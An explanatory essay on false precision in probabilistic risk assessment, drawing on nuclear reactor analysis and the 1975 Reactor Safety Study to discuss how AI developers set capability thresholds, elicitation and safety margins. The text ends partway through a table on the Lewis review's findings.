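# False precision in quantified risk: what nuclear, aerospace and drug regulation teach about AI capability thresholds

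## How a failure probability is calculated, and what an AI capability threshold is

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a system is to fail. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident and combine the probabilities of the steps. The method was developed largely in nuclear power, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used it since the 1970s. Engineers have argued for about as long over whether its estimates are useful for making decisions or obscure how little anyone knows. Critics usually accuse it of false precision, which means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence supports.

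Many developers of the most capable AI systems have adopted capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. Some have begun to publish figures for these thresholds, or for the margin they intend to keep below them.

### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA begins with an outcome to avoid. For a power reactor, this is usually serious damage to the fuel in the core. The core damage frequency is the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year. The analyst then lists initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, a loss of grid power, or a fire or flood inside the building, and estimates the frequency of each.

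The analyst draws an event tree that runs forward in time from each initiating event. The tree forks at every safety system or operator action that should help, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and can end in a safe shutdown or in core damage.

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from a single failure, such as "no cooling water reaches the core", and works backward through its possible causes, joining them with logical ANDs and ORs. If either of two pumps could supply enough water alone, an AND joins their failures, because both have to fail to stop the flow. An OR joins the failure of a pump and the failure of the only valve that feeds it, because either is enough. Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).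 The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants.

Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the forks of the event tree. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all the paths that lead to the same outcome. A real model has thousands of paths. Analysts also have to estimate human error, based on factors such as training and written procedures.

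The calculation can stop at core damage or continue to the release of radioactive material, and then to the resulting deaths and economic losses. Uncertainty grows at each stage. The behaviour of a reactor's protective systems is fairly well understood, but the harm from a release depends on the wind, which is harder to predict.

### One assumption about two pumps

Suppose that an initiating event occurs 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. Two backup pumps stand ready, and either can prevent damage. Each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely, the sum is short:

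0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

That is one damaging accident in a million years. Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once. Perhaps a technician fitted the same wrong part to each. Every pump still fails one time in 100, so anyone who tested the pumps one at a time would see no difference. But the 0.01 now has two parts, 0.001 for shared failures and 0.009 for separate ones, and the sum becomes:

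0.01 per year × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.0000108 per year

The calculated accident rate is about eleven times higher, or one accident in roughly 90,000 years. Engineers call this kind of failure a common-cause failure. It also changes how much extra equipment helps, as the same arithmetic shows for a third pump.

| Share of pump failures that disable every pump | Damaging accidents per million years, two pumps | Damaging accidents per million years, three pumps |
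|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| One in 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One in 10 | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Adding a third pump cuts the accident rate by a factor of 100 if the pumps fail independently, but by only about 7 percent if a tenth of failures affect all the pumps at once.

A tenth is a common rule of thumb, but it is too high for some equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses American plant records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate that, for one category of motor-driven pump, about 1.1 percent of failure events disable both pumps of a pair. In the example, this would give two or three accidents per million years, depending on how one converts a count of events into a probability for each pump. The share also varies with the cause, and the estimate is 3.5 percent for failures that came from the pumps' surroundings, such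 as debris or heat.

So evidence can test the assumption to some extent, but new evidence is becoming scarce. The database behind these estimates gained about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 and about three a year between 2017 and 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make future estimates harder.

When failure records are thin, experts' estimates can differ enormously. Around 1969, American reactor experts disagreed about how often the emergency shutdown system, the scram, would fail after a routine disturbance. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee, estimated that it would fail about once in a thousand demands. His estimate allowed for shared causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor. General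 Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds of a disturbance with a failed scram at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that a senior adviser at the regulator called the company's estimate "nonsense", and that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

### What kind of number comes out

The standard definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

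R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Many people define risk more simply, as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident as the same. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same product, but few governments would treat them alike. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the NRC's research office, prefer the triplet definition. They concede that the product is still common, even in some NRC documents, because it is easy to compare with a numerical goal.

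The definition has an obvious weakness, which is that nobody can list every scenario. The resulting doubt is called completeness uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an entry labelled "other" and estimating its probability as for any listed scenario. They argued that there is always some evidence to use, since an accident nobody has thought of is also one that has not yet happened. This is better than ignoring the gap, but the evidence is weak for the rare accidents that concern reactor analysts. If an unlisted accident had a true frequency of once in a thousand reactor-years, there would still be a better than one-in-three chance of not seeing it in a thousand reactor-years.

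People use the word "probability", the *p* in the triplet, to mean two different things. One is a frequency. If a pump fails 100 times in 10,000 starts, its failure rate is about one in 100. The other is a degree of belief, which Kaplan and Garrick explained with a basket of lottery coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence that someone about to draw a coupon blindfold has that its number will be 632 or less. Probability in this sense can apply to events that will happen only once, and *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives a mission to Mars as the example.

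A core damage frequency can't be counted directly, because no one has observed a reactor for a million years. Siu and colleagues call the average time between such rare events "a theoretical concept". The figure is a belief about a frequency, which analysts assemble from counts of smaller events, such as pump failures, and assumptions about how they combine. Kaplan held that such a belief can still be objective, in the sense that two rational people with identical evidence would have to reach the same probability. He may be right, but experts rarely start from identical evidence or agree on what it implies, and the scram dispute shows how far apart their conclusions can be.

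Analysts also separate chance from ignorance. How many times a pump will fail in its next hundred starts is partly luck, even if its failure rate is known exactly. PRA specialists call this aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about the failure rate itself is epistemic uncertainty, and more testing reduces that doubt. It is also an example of parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of an input. Model uncertainty is doubt about the logic that links the inputs, such as whether the two pumps fail independently. Testing a single pump ten thousand times would settle its failure rate, but it would not show how the two pumps fail together, so the factor of eleven would remain.

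Analysts show how uncertain they are about a frequency by giving a range. Siu and colleagues work through an example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5 percent chance of being below one in a million per reactor-year and a 5 percent chance of being above one in 10,000. They use a curve that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Its most likely value is 1.4 in a million, its median (the value as likely to be too high as too low) is 10 in a million, and its mean is 27 in a million. All three correctly summarize the same state of knowledge, but the largest is nearly twenty times the smallest. A reader who sees only one of them, without the range, can't tell how uncertain the estimate is.

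A single accident also does not settle whether a PRA was right, even if the analysts had rated that accident as very unlikely. Siu and colleagues compare this to rolling two dice, where seven is the most likely total but a roll of twelve does not refute the calculation. The comparison is fair, but it also means that analysts can correct these numbers only slowly from experience.

### Capability thresholds

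A risk threshold, which is a more familiar idea than a capability threshold, limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a possible AI version, in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

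A capability threshold concerns what an AI model can do. A developer might decide, for instance, not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the threshold describes part of a scenario but not its likelihood or the damage it would cause.

That omission is deliberate. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they deal directly with harm to society, but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise settling on an acceptable risk first, using it to help choose the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Connecting the acceptable risk to the capability thresholds requires a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm and serves much the same purpose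 as an event tree.

The drawback of this arrangement is that ability is only a stand-in for risk. The harm from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared everyone else is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk modelling has to go beyond isolated measures of what a model can do and trace how harm would come about. A reactor analyst who stops at core damage also leaves out the resulting harm, but knows far more about what would follow.

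Some rules use an even rougher stand-in, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can easily measure training computation and can predict it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

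Developers and outside evaluators run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. They give the model tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous activity, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and grade the results. Sometimes they compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Someone then has to judge from the results whether the model has the ability that the threshold describes.

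The score depends on the testers as well as on the model. A model often does better with more attempts, more time, better instructions, or software tools that let it search and run programs. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the model's best performance. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the elicitation was.

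A hypothetical developer sets its threshold at 50 tasks out of 100. Its testers get a new model to complete 42, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Three months later, a customer connects the same model to better tools and it completes 55. The testers were honest, but the developer treated 42 as the most the model could do, so it used only ordinary safeguards for a model that could exceed its threshold.

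A safety margin is meant to allow for errors like this one. It is the gap between the point at which people act and the point at which they expect harm. The developer in the example might start preparing stronger safeguards at 35 tasks instead of 50. Starting earlier also gives the developer more time, since safeguards can take months to build and a model still in training may improve between tests.

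The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes two ways to stay confident that a nuclear plant is safe when the risk estimate is uncertain. One is to keep safety margins large enough to cover the uncertainty. The other is to learn more, so that a smaller margin gives the same confidence. An AI developer would learn more by running harder tests, eliciting the model's capabilities more thoroughly and studying how test scores relate to real harm.

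Another difficulty is choosing a unit for the margin. An engineer can state the margin for a steel beam as the load that would break it divided by the load it is expected to carry. A margin of fifteen tasks on a test has no such fixed relation to danger, because the last few tasks before the threshold may be much harder than the rest or only slightly harder. Some developers therefore state the margin as a multiple of training computation, which they can measure. They still have to find out how much more capable a model becomes when that computation doubles.

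## What false precision is, and the arguments for and against putting a number on risk

False precision is stating a quantity more exactly, or with a narrower error band, than the evidence supports. Suppose the records for a backup pump show two failures in 130 starts, and an analyst reports a failure rate of 1.54 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but a pump with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent could plausibly have produced that record, so it doesn't justify the decimals. The report would be falsely precise even if the true rate later turned out to be exactly 1.54 percent, because the analyst didn't have enough evidence to be that exact.

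An inaccurate estimate is far from the truth. If an analyst guesses that a rate is 4 percent, says it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent, and then learns that it is 1 percent, the guess was inaccurate but not falsely precise. Bias is error that is consistently in the same direction. If mechanics never log the failures they fix during routine maintenance, every failure rate calculated from their logs will be too low, however carefully the analyst rounds it.

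Overconfidence is a fault in what a person believes. Someone who claims to be 90 percent sure of each of a hundred ranges, when only fifty of them contain the true value, is overconfident. A colleague who thinks the pump data are nearly worthless, but writes 1.54 percent because the form asks for two decimal places, is being falsely precise without being overconfident.

Psychologists call too much faith in the exactness of one's own beliefs "overprecision", and it is hard to correct. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked people how confident they were in their answers, told them how accurate they had been, and then asked how surprised they were. More confident people were more surprised to be wrong, but this pattern did not hold when the researchers measured confidence by the ranges people gave. That may help explain why people keep giving ranges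 that are too narrow.

### How a wide band can still be too narrow

The usual remedy for a falsely precise figure is to give a range, but a range covers only the uncertainties the analyst included. In the earlier example of two backup pumps and a disturbance that occurs once a century, suppose tests show that each pump fails between one time in 200 and one time in 50. An analyst who assumes that the pumps fail independently will calculate between 0.25 and 4 accidents per million years. That range is wide, since its top is sixteen times its bottom. But if each pump fails one time in 100 and a tenth of those failures disable both pumps, the rate is 10.8 per million years, far above the range.

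That band covers only uncertainty in the model's parameters. In its guide to using risk estimates for changes to a plant's licence, the NRC describes the distribution behind such a band as the analyst's degree of belief, "conditional on the underlying model being correct".

Model uncertainty concerns the logic that links the inputs. According to NRC guidance, it arises when analysts could represent part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. One example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Analysts can give each model a weight and carry the weights through the calculation, as some do for earthquakes. More often they choose one model and check how much the answer changes under another. They may also adopt a "consensus model", which is published, peer reviewed and widely used. The guidance treats this choice as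 essentially removing the need to address the uncertainty. This is practical for a regulator that has to finish a review, but a model can be wrong even when experts agree on it.

Completeness uncertainty comes from gaps in the list of scenarios, some of which analysts know about. A plant's PRA may not cover earthquakes, for example, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, but a deliberately pessimistic estimate can put an upper limit on the risk those would add. Analysts can't set such a limit for failures nobody has recognized, so the NRC relies on safety margins and similar protections. Its licensing guide says the size of an unanalysed contribution is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine.

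The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they can group many similar cases and count the outcomes, as a fire insurer does with houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, added two harder conditions, ambiguity and ignorance. Ambiguity is disagreement among experts about which options, outcomes or harms to consider. Ignorance is not knowing what one does not know. Stirling's example is the damage that seemingly harmless chemicals did to the ozone layer, which early assessments did not list as a possible risk.

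Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. By these definitions, the failure rate of a common pump is a risk in Knight's sense, while a core damage frequency combines counted failures with models that nobody has been able to test as a whole. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) places advanced AI beyond even Knight's uncertainty, because analysts have not yet imagined many of the harms whose probability they would want to estimate.

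### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offered a simple way to take account of such errors. A calculated risk, they argued, is only the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In words, the total risk is the risk if the analysis is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. Readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a 1 percent risk of disaster if it does. The total is:

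0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is eleven times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Applying the same two assumptions to other figures shows that the effect depends on how small the reported risk is.

| Reported risk | Total risk | Total divided by reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,100 | 1.1 |
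| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |

With these assumptions, the total can't fall below about one in 100,000, however small the reported figure is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that low would require more confidence in the argument behind it than anyone can have.

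Ord and colleagues used the rate at which medical journals retract papers to estimate a lower limit on how often serious analyses are flawed. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted, but physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

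"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into failures of theory, model and calculation. When Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, the theory failed, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay was heating the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the theory but left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Putting an uncertainty range around an input would not have revealed any of these errors.

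Their fullest example concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and one analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. That analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

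The safety case had a flaw that experts had missed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the planet's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The weakest input is therefore the risk if the analysis is flawed. It was 1 percent in the example above, but if it were one in a million, the possibility of a flaw would make no difference to the total. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider, so although the formula shows which input matters most, someone still has to guess its value.

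Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate of an ordinary risk as raise it, but when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. In one case they worked through, their method raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. The method may itself be wrong, but a reader who thought it 90 percent likely to be mistaken would still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. A second, independent argument for safety helps more than another decimal place, because the case for safety then fails only if both arguments do.

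### The case against numbers

Critics of quantified risk begin with the judgements that analysts make before they calculate anything. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) gives the example of a chemical store. An analyst could treat it as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater, a source of long-term exposure or the start of a chain of failures next door. Each choice leads to a different figure, and the figure doesn't show which choice the analyst made. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude.

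The critics also argue that audiences drop the caveats. *Implications of excessive precision for risk comparisons* traces several well-known comparisons of risk over four decades. Critics of each one showed that a contradictory ordering was at least as plausible, yet later writers kept using the original results uncritically. Even readers who see a caveat may not react to it. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* describes experiments on communicating the possible health risks of electromagnetic fields. A numerical statement of uncertainty about the size of the risk changed none of the measured reactions, such as how risky people thought the fields were. But telling people in words that it was uncertain whether there was a hazard at all lowered their confidence in the experts' competence, which gives experts a reason to leave such statements out.

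Critics also argue that people overlook dangers that have no number attached. Troxell and colleagues accept that PRA has made systems safer, but think its spread has taught engineers to treat whatever they cannot quantify as less important. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, Wortman and Kee (2022) go further and argue that nobody can assign a probability to an undiscovered failure mode. They say Kaplan and Garrick's entry for "other" accidents has no well-defined value, because the information needed to calculate it does not exist yet.

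Their example is the South Texas nuclear plant, where the reactor shut down unexpectedly on December 18, 1995, and three of its 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of the bottom of the core. The rods had passed their test before the plant returned to full power, but the test timed their fall only until they began to brake. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design were prone to buckle after exposure to radiation. No PRA could have included this specific failure, but the reactor's designers had allowed a margin, so the rods still dropped far enough to keep it shut down.

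Calculated risks can be too high as well as too low, so Wortman and Kee go too far when they conclude that they are always too optimistic. Leaving out a failure mode lowers an estimate, but analysts also make pessimistic simplifications that raise it, and the NRC's licensing guide allows for errors in both directions. The plant's operators may also bring it back under control in ways that no model includes.

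The last argument against quantifying risk is that people can tune the figure to get the answer they want. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* points out that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce their favoured number. American courts sometimes require an agency to quantify a risk before acting on it, hoping to keep the agency within its mandate. Winters (2013) argues in *False Certainty* that this leaves room for political manoeuvring behind an objective-looking figure, and can force an agency to act against a law that tells it to be cautious. A figure can be skewed without anyone cheating, because an analyst who has twenty defensible choices to make and hopes for a particular result can lean slightly towards it on each.

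Few of these critics want to abolish the numbers. Stirling thinks probabilities work well for airline safety statistics or familiar diseases. For other risks, Stirling wants experts to publish several answers, each with its assumptions, and leave officials to choose among them and defend the choice. British civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but the minister who eventually saw them was pleased to have the alternatives.

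### The case for numbers

Defenders reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. George Apostolakis (2003) makes this case in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, drawing on long experience with reactors. Traditional safety engineers also deal in probabilities when they add a backup pump to make an accident less likely, without knowing by how much, and call the plant acceptable once it poses no "undue risk". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on judging risks such as those from AI, similarly argues that when a choice is unavoidable, there is no alternative to using rough and contested probabilities. Even Knight wrote that in a single isolated case there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty.

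A utility might refuse to spend $10 million on a pump that could prevent a $10 billion accident. If money is all that matters, it is acting as if the pump would lower the chance of the accident by less than one in 1,000. This example is a good argument for working out what a decision assumes. But the refusal implies only an upper limit, so the argument supports rough limits and does not justify a figure as precise as 1.54 percent.

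The defenders' second claim is that other people can challenge an assumption once it is written down. According to Apostolakis, nuclear experts before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 believed that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The study estimated one such event in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than they had expected, and found that the consequences would often be milder. It also identified a route, missed by the traditional methods, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis later found the study's error bands too narrow, a flaw the reviewers could identify only because the study had stated them.

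Apostolakis argues that nobody should use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. Alexander and colleagues at the University of York object that this defence depends on being able to tell a good assessment from a bad one, which they call "a black art". The objection matters most in a new field, where the reviewers may share the analysts' blind spots.

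Defenders also say that a PRA can rank risks correctly even when its total is wrong. If every failure rate is three times too low, the total is wrong, but the most dangerous component still ranks first. An early analysis of the power units on the Space Shuttle started from 313 accident scenarios, of which engineers had marked 106 as critical. It attributed 99 percent of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which the engineers had not marked as critical. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, a PRA found that the largest risk to workers was a build-up of vapour in an airlock. The plant was still under construction, so its builders added a vent.

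But those rankings came from the same models as the totals, and the 99 percent is itself a calculated figure. Stirling's 63 energy studies are direct evidence against the general claim, since their overlapping ranges could justify almost any ranking of technologies. Rankings within a single machine are probably more reliable than rankings of a reactor against a coal plant, because one analyst's mistakes tend to affect every entry alike. But an error about common-cause failures would still change the estimates for some scenarios much more than others.

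The defenders' remaining argument is that words hide more than numbers do. Two engineers can agree that a risk is "very low" when one means one in 100 and the other one in a million. Official definitions may not help much. American intelligence agencies tie such phrases to numerical ranges, but an experiment by Wintle and colleagues found that readers still agreed less on their meaning than one would expect. (*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* accepts that the experiment's scoring was arguably too harsh.) The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* deals with the problem by asking scientists and officials to agree in advance on a number for how certain they must be before telling the public that something is "safe".

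Apostolakis acknowledges that PRA handles some things badly or not at all, including operator errors during an accident, software failures and a plant's safety culture, and says that responsible agencies never decide on the calculated risk alone. By this account, experienced analysts care more about the leading scenarios and the uncertainties than about the total risk, and they grow more suspicious as the reported probability gets lower. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

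### What evidence would count

Some of this dispute could be tested by having several teams analyse the same plant separately. If their answers differed by more than their stated bands, the critics would be right that the bands were too narrow. The defenders would be right about rankings if every team put the same scenarios at the top of its list. Stirling's comparison comes close to such a test, but the studies covered different sets of technologies, so some of the spread in their results may be real.

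A run of accidents from causes that no analyst had listed would support Wortman and Kee, while a run from listed causes, at about the calculated rate, would support Apostolakis. The best evidence on whether numbers mislead officials or help them would be a comparison of the decisions people make with and without a figure. Apostolakis considers the effect on decisions more important than whether an old study got its number right.

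For risks too rare to count, Ord and colleagues suggest testing the same model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. This is the most practical test available, and a model that fails it deserves little trust. Passing is weaker evidence, because small accidents may not involve the assumption that matters for the rare ones.

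## Understated error bands: the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972. Critics and defenders eventually agreed that the study's error bands were too narrow, but they still disagreed about whether its risk estimates were too high or too low.

### Why the AEC wanted a probability

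In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, an estimate of the harm a reactor accident could do. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The commission polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. According to Wellock, the report became favourite reading among opponents of nuclear power.

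A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. To put this figure in context, the AEC obtained two estimates of how likely a major accident was. One came from a contractor with few operating records, who could say only that an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. That would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate, which combined failure records with judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered both useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

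In 1966 engineers realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. They could no longer promise that the building would hold in every accident, so they had to argue that a meltdown was too unlikely to matter. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider more kinds of hazard in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving out the worst accidents. A lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the unpublished update.

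The AEC's leaders had mixed motives for commissioning a new study. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, added a section comparing reactors with everyday risks, but resisted any estimate of an accident's consequences, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had called General Electric's scram estimate "nonsense", wondered whether the AEC should attempt such a study before it knew how to do one.

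Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed to lead the study and warned Hanauer that the result would lack precision. In May 1973, before the team had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, and they approved the full study.

### The figure and its band

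About 60 people worked on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They analysed two plants in detail, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, one for each of the two main American reactor types. They drew event trees and fault trees, and where reactor records were insufficient they used failure rates from other industries or engineers' judgement. They estimated the harm from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. They then extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

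The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the final *Reactor Safety Study* that October. The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It estimated that a typical core melt would probably kill no one and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant.

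According to notes under the charts in the executive summary, the reactor probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction. For the core-melt figure, that would mean a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

The executive summary put the chance that any of 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It estimated that hurricanes would kill that many about once in 25 years, and plane crashes once in 2,000 years. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

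These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. According to a footnote, figures for delayed deaths from other hazards were not available, which was a fair reason to leave delayed deaths out of the charts. But for a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance, a separate table listed 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, so the total could reach thousands. For comparison, it also listed the 17,000 cancers a year that the same population would normally have.

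The chart notes also gave error bands for the other hazards. For the worst disasters on record, such as the deadliest hurricanes, the true probability might be twenty times lower than the estimate or five times higher. The stated band was narrower for reactor accidents of a kind nobody had ever seen.

### Objections from the regulator's staff and from outside

The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed a draft of the study in late 1974. In their published comments (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974), they called it "a significant breakthrough" and agreed that the risk was very low, but they thought the estimated core-melt frequency was much too high. For example, the study team had taken its pipe-failure rates partly from oil refineries and chemical plants, where inspection was less strict. The staff thought this and similar choices made the estimated frequency of coolant leaks ten to a hundred times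 too high.

Yet these sympathetic reviewers also objected to the error band. They wrote that the team had calculated uncertainties for the accident sequences but had asserted one for the final risk "without any calculational basis being given". The Lewis review later became known for this criticism, but the regulator had it on file a year before the study's final report came out.

The staff also found gaps in the list of accidents. They called the treatment of earthquakes too shallow to support the conclusion that earthquakes hardly mattered. They asked the team to calculate the risk of a control rod shooting out of the core, because this might be about as likely as other severe accidents the team had included. They said the team had not properly allowed for design or manufacturing errors that disable several identical parts at once. They also asked for a discussion of fire, which in a cable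 room might disable many systems together. Four months later, in March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many systems in this way. The final report analyzed that fire in an appendix but still did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Henry Kendall, a physicist who had helped found the group, made its case on television in January 1979, in *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He called the study's central findings "technically bankrupt" but did not allege dishonesty. He argued that with so much uncertainty "you cannot exclude the possibility that the reactors are genuinely unsafe", though he said this could not be proven and "may not even be true". His argument was about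 the width of the error band, which is easier to defend than a claim that the risk is high.

### What the Lewis review found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, disliked how people were using the study. Supporters of a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents had cited it as reassurance. At Udall's urging, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included both critics and defenders of the study.

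Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were "unable to determine" whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. They judged a factor of 5 too small, but did not have time to work out a better one.

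The reviewers could not tell whether the study's overall risk estimate was too high or too low, because some of the errors they found raised it, others lowered it, and they could quantify only a few.

| Choice in the study | Effect on the estimated risk | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident | Too high | Unknown, but major |
| Using regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions | Too high | Unknown |
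| Adding a tenth of the probability of each neighbouring category of release | Too high | Small |
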